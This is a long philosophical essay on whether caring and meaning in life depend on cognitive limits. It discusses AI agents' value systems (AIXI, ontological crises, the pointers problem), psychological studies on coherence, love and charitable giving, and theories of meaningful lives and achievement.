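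In Helm's view, caring appears as a pattern of emotions and desires that all concern the same thing. Someone who cares about a goal wants to achieve it, fears for it when it is in danger, hopes when it comes within reach, and gets angry with people who obstruct it. No single emotion is enough, because a person can be briefly furious about something that doesn't matter to them. The pattern also has to include emotions the person would feel in situations that never arise. If a woman's father has always been healthy, part of her caring about him is that she would be frightened if he fell ill.

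AIXI also fails this test, at least if its rewards are only numbers in a calculation. Helm's account is harder to apply to an all-knowing agent. Hope and most kinds of fear, two of the emotions he mentions, require uncertainty, so the agent's pattern of emotions would lack them.

These gaps would not be evidence that the all-knowing animal doesn't care, because the pattern consists of responses that fit the circumstances. A widow can still care about her dead husband even though she no longer fears for his health. The animal could likewise dread its companion's death, delight in her recovery from an illness and be angry with whoever injured her. These responses all concern the same companion. Anyone using Helm's account to argue that caring depends on cognitive limits would first have to show that dread, joy, anger and grief all depend on them.

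### Goals in a world that turns out differently

Complete knowledge could end caring in another way. People care about friends, homes and countries, which are parts of a simplified picture of the world. A mind that saw the world in full detail might not find friends, homes or countries in it, and would then have nothing to care about.

De Blanc (2011) gave a precise version of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology, in his sense, is the set of states or things that an agent's model of the world contains. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and then it can no longer tell whether it is succeeding.

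De Blanc's remedy is to translate between the models. For each state $s$ of the new model, the agent works out how far it corresponds to each state $t$ of the old one, as a probability $\phi(t\mid s)$. The value of the new state is then an average of the old values:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_t \phi(t\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long, then discovers that there are five. The agent wants to stand at the right-hand end, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. A simple program looked for the translation between the old and new models that let each reproduce, as accurately as possible, the other's predictions about the results of the agent's moves and what it would see. In the best translation, the end squares of the new corridor corresponded to the old ends, and the squares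 next to them to the squares next to the old ends. The new middle square corresponded to each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about a half. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, as one would hope.

If the agent had wanted to be on the second square from the left, the same translation would have given the new second square a value of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. After learning more about the corridor, the agent would still have had a goal, though a slightly less precise one. De Blanc warns that his method is makeshift and takes too much computation for large models. An agent with unlimited computation would not have the second problem.

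AIXI avoids the problem because its goal concerns only the reward signal, whose definition doesn't depend on what the world is made of. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually want it to change something in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for that change.

His translation also leaves out why the agent wanted to be in a particular place. If it wanted to be at the right-hand end for the view, but the window turned out to be on the fourth of five squares, it would still go to the fifth. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses a case from American law to show why such reasons matter. Landowners traditionally controlled everything above their land, to an indefinite height, so when aeroplanes arrived, every flight across the country risked being a long series of trespasses. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court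 upheld the change in 1946. Landowners could still do most of what they had wanted their land for. A bare list of their preferences could not have shown this, because it would only have ranked owning the sky higher than not owning it.

Sotala proposes that human values are concepts with feelings attached. A concept groups together situations that have brought rewards in the past, and people come to value those situations for their own sake. The feeling can spread, as when someone attacked in a street becomes afraid at the thought of walking there. He builds on the distinction in machine learning between a reward, which an agent gets now, and a value, which estimates the rewards a situation will lead to. He doesn't claim to have confirmed the theory, and says it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

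If Sotala is right, cognitive limits may play a larger part in caring than the orthogonality thesis suggests. Human love would then come partly from a mental shortcut that keeps working after its original purpose has gone. A baby gets food and comfort from her father, so her idea of him acquires a warm feeling. The feeling remains forty years later, when he is the one who needs feeding. It acts as a stored estimate of how good it is to have him around, which an agent that could calculate all its future rewards would not need. AIXI recalculates its expected rewards in every cycle, so it would stop including a father in its plans as soon as he was no longer a source of reward.

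This is the best argument that caring comes from limits, but it describes only one way of coming to value a person for their own sake. A designer could instead give an unlimited agent the father's welfare as a final goal from the start. And a daughter who already loved her father would not have to recalculate what she gains from loving him, even if she became able to.

### A friend made of particles

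Suppose the woman wants her old friend Ruth to be happy. She then learns that Ruth is a pattern of about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> atoms, none of which is happy.

In *The Pointers Problem*, the researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on "latent variables", which are things in people's models of the world that they cannot observe directly. Ruth's happiness is one of these, and the woman infers it from smiles and phone calls. But she wants Ruth to be happy, not just to look happy, so a stream of cheerful forged messages would not give her what she wants. Wentworth points out that this creates a puzzle, because people's values concern the real world, yet people state them in terms of things that may not exist outside their models.

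The physics doesn't give the woman a reason to care about Ruth's atoms instead of Ruth. Most of the water in Ruth's body will be replaced within a month or so, and the woman doesn't care what happens to it after that. Nor does the physics show that Ruth doesn't exist, even though a list of atoms has no entry for her. Ruth remembers their school days and laughs at bad puns because of how her atoms are arranged, and that arrangement is as real as the atoms.

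The woman needs a way to sort complete physical states into those where Ruth is happy, those where she isn't, and those where Ruth doesn't exist. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats every outcome roughly this way, as a set of fully detailed possible worlds. The Eiffel Tower's being in Rome, for example, is the set of all such worlds where the tower is in Rome, whatever else is true in them. "Ruth is happy" is also an enormous set of detailed worlds. The woman could never list them, but she can usually tell whether the actual world is one of them by asking Ruth how she is.

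An all-knowing agent could tell exactly which possible worlds are ones where Ruth is happy. It would never mistake a fixed grin for a real smile, so it could pursue Ruth's happiness more reliably than the woman can. Knowing everything wouldn't make it care about atoms instead. Wentworth stresses that the difficulty isn't a lack of detail. He values people and trees, and says he doesn't directly care about molecules, even though the things he values depend on them.

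Some cases would remain hard even for an all-knowing agent. Imagine a machine that scans a woman's friend Ruth, destroys her and builds two exact copies. The woman has always thought of Ruth as one person, and her idea of Ruth now fits both copies equally well. More physics won't settle which copy, if either, is her friend. It helps to ask what she valued. Either copy will do if she valued Ruth's humour and company. But if it mattered that Ruth herself had sat beside her hospital bed, perhaps neither will. An all-knowing agent would know every fact about the machine and might still find that what it cares about had never covered such a case.

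Some values do fail when people learn more. A man who leaves out food for his grandmother's ghost wants the ghost to be content. If there are no ghosts, no way of grouping physical states will pick one out. He is mistaken about what exists, which is different from having a simplified idea of something real. The woman would be in his position only if she had cared about Ruth purely as an immaterial soul. If she cared about the person who answers the phone, she can still call that evening and ask about Ruth's bad knee, even though she now knows more about what a knee is.

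## Whether people find more meaning in a simpler picture

The Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi (1798–1837) thought that people usually lose something when they exchange illusions for truth, and he often returned to this idea in his notebook, the *Zibaldone*. In one passage he calls noble actions and feelings "real and genuine illusions" whose value must fall as reason spreads. The economist Scott Sumner quotes it in *Nostalgia for a black and white world*, a post on his blog The Money Illusion. On 18 August 1821 Leopardi wrote that memories and hopes are more beautiful than the present because only the present appears in its true shape, and "all truth is ugly". In an entry of 12 July 1823, included in the English selection *From “Zibaldone di pensieri”* (2010), he describes the educated people of his day as having no illusions or passions left, and asks how anyone could write poetry for them.

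Leopardi was partly describing himself. In an entry of 1 July 1820, he says that he had changed from a poet into a philosopher within about a year, and that the beauty of nature now left him "cold as stone". But he also says that during that year his eyesight failed, he could no longer pass the time reading, and he began to give up hope. Those troubles could have made nature look bleak to him even if he had learned nothing new about it.

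Someone who loses an illusion, like a man who stops believing in his grandmother's ghost, also doesn't see anything real in more detail. Leopardi comes closer to the question of detail on 4 March 1821, when he describes a poet so overwhelmed by nature that ideas swarm in his head and he can't pick any out. The poet has too much to take in, which is a problem only for a mind with limited attention.

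Sumner thinks something like Leopardi's loss happened to him. As a young man he cared a lot about who won presidential elections. Later he concluded that both American parties had expanded government at times and reduced it at others, and that they supported many of the same wars. He now watches politics like a scientist watching an ant colony, and wonders whether he is too rational for his own good. But he had learned that less depended on elections than he had thought, which is a good reason to care less about them. If he had discovered that the parties differed more than he thought, he might have cared more. One reader replied that learning why the stars burn had not diminished the stars.

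### What the argument predicts

According to the five premises, meaning requires simplified concepts and emotions, which people have however much they learn. The premises therefore don't imply that people who know more will find less meaning, or that simplifying further would add meaning.

Leopardi makes a stronger claim, that meaning declines as knowledge grows. If that were generally true of people, we could reasonably expect, though not with certainty, that a mind that knew everything would find no meaning at all. Researchers can also test the claim. If it is right, people should find life more meaningful when they see it as a neat pattern or story, be happier with a partner whose faults they overlook, and care less as more victims come into view. If emotions work because they are crude, people who make fine distinctions among their feelings should also cope worse than people who don't.

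### Patterns and life stories

*Encounters With Objective Coherence and the Experience of Meaning in Life* (Heintzelman, Trent and King, 2013) tested whether merely seeing a pattern makes life feel more meaningful. In two experiments, with 214 people in all, participants rated photographs of trees in different seasons. Some people saw the seasons in a repeating order and others in a random order. In two more experiments, with 229 people, participants read sets of three words. In some sets, all the words were linked to a fourth, as "coin", "quick" and "spoon" are linked to "silver", while other sets, such as "coin", "big" and "tennis", had no such link. In all four experiments, people who saw the orderly material then rated their lives as more meaningful, although their mood was no different.

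The repeating seasons can be compressed into a list of four and an instruction to repeat them, while a random order of the sixteen photographs requires a list of sixteen seasons. If such a small saving made people's lives feel more meaningful, that would be striking support for the idea that meaning comes from simplification.

Exposure to coherence probably didn't make people find more meaning in life. *The effects of exposure to objective coherence on perceived meaning in life* (Ratner, Burrow and Thoemmes, 2016) repeated two of the experiments with the original materials and much larger samples, after the analysis plan had been published. The table compares the results. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

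| Experiment | People, 2013 | Effect, 2013 | People, 2016 | Effect, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 137 | *d* = 0.37 | 478 | *d* = 0.06 |
| Words | 169 | *d* = 0.44 | 291 | *d* = 0.10, in the opposite direction |

Neither new effect was distinguishable from chance. Under the assumptions Ratner and colleagues chose, each result was about five times as likely if the pattern made no difference as if it did. Two of the researchers had already tried three variations of the tree experiment and found no effect. Ratner and colleagues warn that one failed replication doesn't disprove an effect. When they pooled their results with the original four, the average effect was still about 0.25, but the old and new results differed too much for that average to mean much.

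Even a reliable effect would have been ambiguous, because someone who notices that the seasons repeat can describe the photographs more briefly but also knows something about them that other people have missed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Encountering Connections May Make Life Feel More Meaningful*, the original researchers think the feeling of meaning signals when the world is making sense. On that view, an agent that saw every pattern should have the feeling more often than people do.

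Research on life stories has found more support for this idea. The mythologist Joseph Campbell argued that many of the world's best-known stories follow one plot, in which a hero leaves home on a quest, overcomes obstacles with friends' help, and returns changed to benefit the community. In *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life*, Rogers, Chicas and colleagues (2023) reduced his seventeen steps to seven elements and asked 592 Americans how closely their own lives resembled such a story. Those who saw a closer resemblance also found their lives much more meaningful, with a standardised coefficient of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the two questionnaires overlap. Agreeing that "my life has a clear objective" counted towards being a hero, and agreeing that one has compelling life goals counted towards purpose, which the researchers treat as part of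 meaning.

Their experiments are better evidence. In one, 381 people answered writing prompts that led them either to retell their lives as a hero's journey or to describe neutral matters such as their homes and possessions. On a seven-point scale, the first group then rated the meaning in their lives at an average of 5.14 and the second at 4.83, an effect of *d* = 0.22. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would score higher than one from the second about 56 per cent of the time.

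In another experiment, with 449 people, Rogers and colleagues separated the exercise into two parts. Some people answered questions about the elements, such as who had helped them and what had stood in their way, but in random order and without any mention of heroes. Others described episodes in which they were an "epic hero" without going through the elements. Their average ratings of meaning were:

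| | Questions about the elements | No questions about the elements |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing oneself as a hero | 5.73 | 5.49 |
| Not seeing oneself as a hero | 5.46 | 5.20 |

Each part added roughly a quarter of a point. In a later article for Scientific American, the researchers stress that doing only one part had a much smaller effect than doing both. The averages are consistent with this, but the differences between the full exercise and either half were small enough that they could be due to chance.

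It is hard to say how much of this comes from simplification. To answer the questions about helpers and obstacles, people had to recall more of their lives, which gave them a more detailed picture to think about. Seeing oneself as an epic hero leaves a lot out, but it is also flattering, and that may explain some of the effect. A better test would compare the heroic story with one that was equally flattering but much more complicated.

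### Making sense and mattering

People who say that their lives are meaningful may mean that life makes sense, that it has a purpose or that it matters. In *Meaning is about mattering*, Costin and Vignoles (2020) measured all three, along with how meaningful people found their lives, in 168 students and later in 442 people recruited online. They then tested how well each of the three predicted judgements of meaning a month later. In both groups, people's sense that they mattered predicted their later judgements, but their sense that life made sense and their sense of purpose did not.

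Costin and Vignoles also point out that earlier studies may have built the link between coherence and meaning into their questions. One widely used questionnaire measures meaning partly by asking people whether they understand their life's meaning. Anyone who finds life coherent is likely to say they do, which raises their meaning score whether or not coherence makes life feel more meaningful.

A sense of coherence might take longer than one month to have an effect. Still, if mattering counts most, a simpler picture of one's life has no obvious advantage. It might have one if people could feel that they matter only by ignoring how large the universe is. But many people feel that they matter because they matter to those around them, as Costin and Vignoles suggest. The woman's father is glad when she comes home, and the size of the universe doesn't affect that.

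### Seeing a partner's faults

Leopardi's view seems most plausible in love, since most people can think of a romance that ended when one person got to know the other properly. Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996), in *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, asked dating and married couples to rate themselves, their partners and their ideal partner on a list of virtues and faults. People tended to rate their partners more favourably than the partners rated themselves. Those who idealised their partners more were happier with the relationship, as were those whose partners idealised them more. In a companion study, the same researchers followed 121 dating couples for a year. The couples who idealised each other most at the start were the most likely to stay together, and they came to have fewer conflicts and doubts.

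The researchers had no independent record of what anyone was like, so they compared people's descriptions of their partners with the partners' descriptions of themselves. A woman who calls her husband patient when he calls himself impatient may be idealising him, or he may be modest. Happiness could also cause the favourable description, though the companion study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

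A favourable picture of a partner can be complex. In *The (Mental) Ties That Bind*, Murray and Holmes (1999) report that relationships did better when people connected a partner's faults with virtues. For example, someone might say that a boyfriend's stubbornness is maddening but comes from having principles. This takes more thought than overlooking the stubbornness or holding it against him.

*To Know You Is to Love You* (Neff and Karney, 2005) separated newlyweds' overall opinion of their spouse from their opinion of the spouse's specific traits. Nearly all of them thought very highly of their spouse overall, but some judged the specific traits much more accurately than others. Wives who were more accurate gave their husbands better support and were less likely to divorce. A wife who knows that her husband is bad with money, for example, can love him and manage the money herself. Husbands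 showed no such pattern, but the result for wives is the reverse of what Leopardi would predict.

### Telling feelings apart

People also differ in emotional granularity, which is how finely they distinguish their own emotions. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate several emotions many times over days or weeks. If someone's ratings of anger, sadness and fear always rise and fall together, that person is mostly reporting that they feel bad. Someone with high granularity might rate their anger high on a day when they rate their sadness and fear low.

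In *Knowing What You're Feeling and Knowing What to Do About It*, Barrett, Gross and colleagues (2001) had 53 people keep a diary of their strongest emotional experience each day for two weeks. Those who distinguished their negative emotions more finely reported doing more to manage them, especially when the emotions were intense. Kashdan, Ferssizidis and colleagues (2010) followed 106 underage drinkers for three weeks. When they felt very bad before drinking, those who distinguished their emotions more finely drank less.

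This might be because specific feelings are easier to act on. A man who knows only that he feels terrible after visiting his father has little idea what to do about it. If he can tell that he feels guilty rather than angry, he can visit more often or apologise for the last visit.

Both studies are correlational, and granularity may matter less than they suggest. Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues (2019) analysed fifteen datasets on people's daily emotions. After accounting for how good or bad people felt on average and how much this varied, they found that granularity and other complex measures added little information about well-being. This weakens the case that fine distinctions help, but does not support the idea that they do harm. The studies also do not show that a person could do without simplified categories, because even "guilt" groups together many different occasions.

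### One child and many

The best-known evidence that people care more when given a simpler picture comes from a study of charitable giving. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of people facing hunger in several African countries gave $1.14, and those who received both Rokia's story and the statistics gave $1.43.

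The last figure seems to support Leopardi. This group knew everything the first group knew and more, and gave almost a dollar less.

However, the finding has not held up well. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated two of the original experiments with about a thousand people and found practically no difference between donations to one identified child and donations to many unnamed victims. Adding statistics to the child's story made no clear difference either. The results are not strictly comparable, because these participants only said what they would give, while the original participants gave real money. But an earlier review of 41 results had also found an average correlation of just 0.05. Maier and colleagues reanalysed that review and found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish results supporting the effect.

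Even if the identifiable victim effect is real, at least when the victim is a poor child with a photograph, it isn't clear that people are responding to the simpler picture. People who gave more to Rokia had been told more about her, including her name and age, and had seen her face. The statistic "three million people face hunger" is far more compressed, since it describes three million lives in five words.

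For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked three groups of shoppers what their households would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The first group therefore offered about four cents per bird, and the last group less than a twentieth of a cent.

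The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people who answer such questions imagine a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. Their answers depend on how much the image upsets them, and the image is the same in all three groups. If this is right, people feel something for the birds because they have a simple picture of one, but the picture leaves out how many there are. An agent that could attend to every bird individually would take into account the difference between 2,000 birds and 200,000.

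The shoppers may have been less confused than their answers suggest. The researchers also told them what share of all the birds was at stake, which ranged from "much less than 1 per cent" to "about 2 per cent", so anyone who went by the percentages might have thought the groups were fairly similar. No ordinary household could pay a hundred times $80 for nets, either. Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and had an interest in showing that surveys like this are a poor guide to environmental damage. But other surveys have found that people's answers often rise much more slowly than the numbers they are asked about.

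### Looking again

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch held that love is a way of seeing someone accurately. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she imagines a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but unpolished, noisy and tiresomely juvenile. The mother is too polite to let this show. But she admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous. "Let me look again," she thinks. Gradually she comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, and youthful instead of juvenile.

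Murdoch adds that the couple may have emigrated, or the daughter-in-law may have died, so nothing in the mother's behaviour can account for the change. The mother also has no new facts. She attends more patiently and fairly to what she already knows, and Murdoch thinks this lets her see what was there all along. On this view, the mother sees her daughter-in-law more accurately as she comes to care more about her, and she did not love her when she had the simpler picture of her as just a type of girl.

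A reader of the research on couples might suspect the mother of idealising her daughter-in-law. If the daughter-in-law would call herself noisy and the mother now calls her high-spirited, Murray and colleagues would count the mother's description as favourable. Murdoch concedes that some people would say the mother was deluding herself, but says she is imagining a case where they would be wrong, which she is entitled to do. Her example shows that love and accuracy can increase together, but not how often they do, since a different mother who looked again might find that her daughter-in-law was unkind.

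Murdoch also thinks that self-centred fantasy is the main thing that stops people from seeing each other truly. The mother was jealous, and with a perfect memory she might simply have remembered every slight. A mind without cognitive limits could be jealous too, if it wanted someone's affection for itself. It would know every fact about the daughter-in-law but might still dwell on how noisy she was at breakfast. Complete knowledge would remove the mistakes that jealousy encourages, such as taking shyness for rudeness. Whether it would also remove the ill will depends on whether Murdoch was right that seeing someone truly includes seeing them kindly.

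### Loving people one has never met

The kind of attention Murdoch describes takes time, and nobody could give it to eight billion people. In *Love First*, the philosopher P. Quinn White asks whether we can love everyone anyway. He takes love to involve being emotionally vulnerable to how someone fares and treating their interests as especially strong reasons to act. Loving a particular person in this way requires some acquaintance with them, if only through a photograph or a letter. White argues that there is another kind of love, directed at everyone who fits a description.

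White's example is Jack Miller, who is going to a family reunion and buys toys for all the young Millers, though he hasn't met many of them and isn't sure how many there are. According to White, Jack loves the Millers, whoever they may be, and a new baby is included from birth. He can't love the children he hasn't met as particular individuals. He also doesn't just love the family as an institution, as a patriarch might who cared about its reputation and despised most of its members. And he isn't merely preparing to love the children when they meet, because he might buy the toys knowing he was too ill to attend.

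This example supports the value of simplified concepts better than any of the experiments do. The concept "Miller" leaves out almost everything about each child, and it lets Jack love children he knows nothing else about. Jack finds it hard to love his uncle Gary for himself, because he can't stand Gary's bigoted opinions, but he can love him as one of the Millers. Looking again at Gary, as Murdoch recommends, might only make him harder to love.

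The simpler picture lets Jack love more people, though less personally, and White does not think this general love can replace the particular kind. If Jack loved his sister Jane only as one of the Millers, she could fairly complain that he loved her no differently from cousins he had never met. White similarly thinks that people who fully loved everyone in this way could never act on their special love for family and friends. He concludes that they should only approximate it, and should at least respect everyone.

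An unlimited agent would not have to choose between the two. White remarks that God could perhaps love every human being as people love each of their friends. An agent that knew every young Miller could choose each child's toy with that child in mind. It could also love them all as Millers, since it could use that concept without forgetting anything about each child.

White mentions another difficulty that more knowledge would not remove. Loving someone in particular seems to mean treating them as special, and it is hard to see how everyone could be special. Parents of several children manage this to some extent, because each child can be irreplaceable without being the favourite. The difficulty is worse when the children's interests conflict. If two of them need the last seat in a lifeboat, a parent cannot give it to both, even if the parent knows everything about them.

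### From people to a mind without limits

The researchers in these experiments changed what people saw or how they described it, but not their ordinary limits on knowledge, memory and attention. We might therefore learn nothing about an unlimited agent even from a solid finding that people care less when they know more. A reader who feels nothing after 200 case histories of hungry children may be exhausted, which happens because human attention is limited. To the extent that people lose feeling because they are overwhelmed, we have less reason to expect the same loss in a mind that can't be overwhelmed.

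Evidence on the other side has a similar weakness. The wives who saw their husbands accurately still knew only a tiny part of what there was to know, so their marriages don't show that love would survive knowing everything. But they are a counterexample to the general rule that people care less when they see more. Someone who argues for premise 5 from everyday disappointments, as Leopardi's readers might, needs that rule to be at least roughly true.

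A more useful experiment would add detail to people's picture of someone without making it more or less flattering, and would give them plenty of time to take it in. Suppose the woman reads four thousand of her father's old letters and feels less for him than before. She may have found out something bad about him, or she may just be tired from reading. An all-knowing agent would also know anything bad she had found out, but it wouldn't get tired.

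## Whether an unlimited agent's life could be meaningful

An all-knowing daughter could know every word of her father's letters and still love him just as much, but that wouldn't settle whether her life was meaningful. Meaning in life is a kind of value, and a person can care deeply about something that doesn't give their life that value. According to Premise 4, a meaningful life requires simplified concepts and emotions. Few philosophical theories of meaning in life use those terms. Their conditions are things like wanting what one does, doing something worthwhile or making sense of one's life. Testing the premise requires checking whether a mind without cognitive limits could meet each condition.

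### Wanting what one does

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it rolls back down. In *Good and Evil* (1970), the philosopher Richard Taylor imagined two variations. In one, the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds a beautiful temple with them. In the other, nothing lasts, but the gods give Sisyphus an irrational urge to push stones, so he spends eternity doing exactly what he wants. Taylor thought the second change did more to make Sisyphus's life meaningful, because once the temple was finished, Sisyphus could only look at it and would soon be bored. Kauppinen's *Against Seizing the Day* raises a similar question about people who achieve something as great as going to the Moon and then have to decide what to do next. Taylor concluded that a life gets its meaning from within, from the will to do what one is doing.

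Taylor's Sisyphus already knows almost everything about his future. If he also knew to the millimetre where the stone would stop each time, he could still want to push it just as much. An all-knowing agent can therefore meet Taylor's condition of wanting to do what it does.

Frankfurt holds that a life is meaningful to the extent that someone cares about or loves something. If caring doesn't depend on cognitive limits, his condition doesn't either. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument for theories like his that might tie meaning to limited attention. The argument is that meaning often comes from losing oneself in an activity, and an agent with unlimited attention could never be so absorbed in gardening that it forgot the time. However, the argument contrasts absorption with boredom and frustration, and a gardener can keep track of the time without being bored or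 frustrated.

These subjective theories may be too easy to satisfy. Critics imagine someone whose great aim is to keep exactly 3,732 hairs on their head, or to collect a big ball of string. If wanting is enough, AIXI's life would be meaningful as long as AIXI wanted its reward, whatever it had to do to get it. Some subjectivists accept conclusions like this, but readers who can't will want a theory that also requires the activity to be worth doing.

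### Doing something worthwhile

Objective theories usually start from the good, the true and the beautiful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are rough labels for love and morality, intellectual reflection, and creative work. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that people gain meaning by exercising their rational nature in exceptional ways. In *Meaning in Life* (2013), he adds that they should direct it towards the fundamental conditions of human existence. Albert Einstein did this by working out how space and time are related, and Nelson Mandela by fighting for people's freedom.

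An all-knowing agent could not have discovered relativity, as Einstein did, because nobody can discover what they already know. It could still teach relativity to others, and wisdom and education also count as sources of meaning. It could also do good. A doctor who knew which drug would cure each patient would help far more people than one who had to guess, and on theories that measure meaning by good consequences, her life would be extremely meaningful.

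Creative work is less straightforward. An agent that knew every possible tune could never come up with one that was new to it, but it could pick out a tune and play it to people who had never heard it. This would be creative if creativity means bringing something good into the world, but not if it means arriving at an idea that is new to its creator.

Being all-knowing could also harm close relationships. Some philosophers argue that an all-knowing God would make human lives less meaningful by depriving people of control over who knows their most intimate secrets. The woman's father might feel that he had nothing left to confide to an all-knowing daughter. One reply to the argument about God is that a morally perfect God would choose not to know everything about people. The daughter couldn't do this and remain all-knowing. But she could wait until her father was ready to talk about his drinking,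 as people do when they have guessed a friend's secret. He would still have less privacy than most fathers, and their relationship might suffer for it.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Susan Wolf (2010) combines the subjective and objective approaches, defending the view that meaning comes from loving something that deserves love. Someone who loves long-distance spitting fails her test because spitting isn't worthy enough, and someone who does valuable charity work but finds it tedious fails because they don't love it. Neither condition requires ignorance, so an all-knowing daughter who loved her father and looked after him well would pass.

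### Making sense, and going beyond one's limits

Joshua Seachris and Joshua Lewis Thomas defend different versions of the view that a life has meaning if it makes sense within a wider frame of reference. On this view, more knowledge should help. An all-knowing agent would know where it came from, what it had caused and how its life fitted into the history of the universe. It couldn't search for the meaning of its life, but only because it would already know whatever there was to find.

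Some philosophers who connect meaning with life stories give special weight to stories of growth, in which something bad leads to something better. An agent that had always known everything couldn't grow by learning from its mistakes, but it might grow by changing what it cares about. For example, a man who abandons a friend in trouble may know exactly what he is doing, and then spend years making up for it. He grows because what he cares about changes, even if he never learns a new fact.

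Robert Nozick held that people give their lives meaning by transcending their limits and connecting with something of value beyond themselves. His theory requires a limit, but being a separate person with one body and a short life is enough. A woman who looks after her father goes beyond herself, and she would still do so if she knew everything about him.

Neil Levy's theory is the exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy ties meaning to progress towards ends that nobody can fully achieve, because people's knowledge of those ends changes as they approach them. Someone who campaigns for justice might begin by wanting fair trials, then realise that poor defendants can't afford good lawyers, and later that the laws themselves favour the rich. An all-knowing agent's idea of justice could never develop in this way, because the agent would understand from the start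 what justice required. AIXI's unlimited computation wouldn't prevent such development, since AIXI still has to learn about the world.

Levy's theory supports the argument's conclusion less than this suggests. In his 2005 article on people who cut down on work to spend more time at home, he proposes the condition for the highest degree of meaning, which he calls superlative meaning. He accepts that friendship and family also make lives meaningful. If he is right, an all-knowing agent could still have a meaningful life, though not the most meaningful kind.

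| Theory | What a meaningful life requires | Does this require a cognitive limit? | Could an all-knowing agent have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Wanting to do what one does | No | Yes |
| Frankfurt | Caring about or loving something | No | Yes |
| Metz | Using reason exceptionally well on fundamental matters | Only for discovery | Yes |
| Wolf | Loving something worthwhile and engaging with it | No | Yes |
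| Thomas and Seachris | A life that makes sense in a wider frame | No | Yes |
| Nozick | Connecting with value beyond one's own limits | No, other limits are enough | Yes, if it has other limits |
| Levy | Progress towards ends that one comes to understand along the way | Yes | Yes, but not of the highest degree |

"Yes" in the last column means that complete knowledge wouldn't stop the agent from meeting the condition. Laplace's demon would still fail to meet most of the conditions, because it knows things but does nothing else.

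### Whether an all-knowing agent could achieve anything

The table may seem too generous. People admire Einstein and Mandela partly for how hard they had to work, and an agent that knew the answer to every question might find everything easy. In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argues that the difficulty of an achievement adds to its value, beyond the value of what it produces, such as a cure for cancer or a work of art.

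Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that leads to a product. Winning the lottery isn't an achievement because it isn't difficult, and reaching the top of Everest by helicopter isn't one either. Tying one's shoelaces is normally too easy to count, but it is an achievement for Jim, who has only one arm. The product may have no value of its own, as with crossing the finish line of a marathon. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, competence requires roughly that people know what they are doing, and a task is difficult if it takes effort.

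Bradford explains the value of difficulty with a theory, going back to Aristotle, that exercising characteristic human capacities is good. She argues that the will is one of these capacities and that people exercise it most when they do something difficult.

An agent that knew every solution would be perfectly competent, but many kinds of tasks would no longer be difficult for it. It could fill in a crossword as fast as it could write, prove theorems without searching for a proof, and win at chess with almost no thought. If Bradford is right, none of these would be achievements.

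Knowing how to do something isn't the same as having done it, though. An all-knowing climber would know every handhold on Everest and would still have to drag a tired body up the mountain in thin air. A limit on power can therefore make a task difficult for a mind without cognitive limits. So can a limit on time, if it forces the agent to work harder. An all-knowing sculptor would know where to place every blow of the chisel, but finishing a marble statue in a month would be much harder for her than finishing it in a year. (Time alone isn't enough. Waiting ten years for a tree to grow is slow, but it isn't difficult.)

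Some tasks are difficult because of what a person risks losing by doing them. Pittard (2021), in *Worship and the Problem of Divine Achievement*, recalls Wesley Autrey, who was waiting for a New York subway train with his young daughters in January 2007 when a student had a seizure and fell onto the tracks. As a train approached, Autrey jumped down and lay on top of him between the rails. Five carriages passed a few inches above them, and both survived.

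Jumping would have taken Autrey less courage if he had known that neither of them would be hurt. But if he had known that he would lose a leg, it would have taken at least as much courage as it did. Even an all-knowing agent could find it very hard to decide to accept a certain harm.

### Difficulty for a being with unlimited power

Pittard's main concern is God, who seems to have no limits of either kind. If nothing is difficult for God, then on Bradford's theory God has achieved nothing, and Pittard argues that people would then have no reason to admire God the way they admire Autrey. Whether this follows depends on what effort is.

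One account measures effort by the share of their strength people use. Lifting a bag with milk in it takes a toddler great effort and an adult hardly any. On this account, a God with infinite strength could never put much effort into a finite task, while an all-knowing agent with an ordinary body could exert as much effort as anyone. Bradford suggests that God's creation of the world may come closest to infinitely intense effort, but Pittard replies that, on her own account, effort depends on what the agent is capable of.

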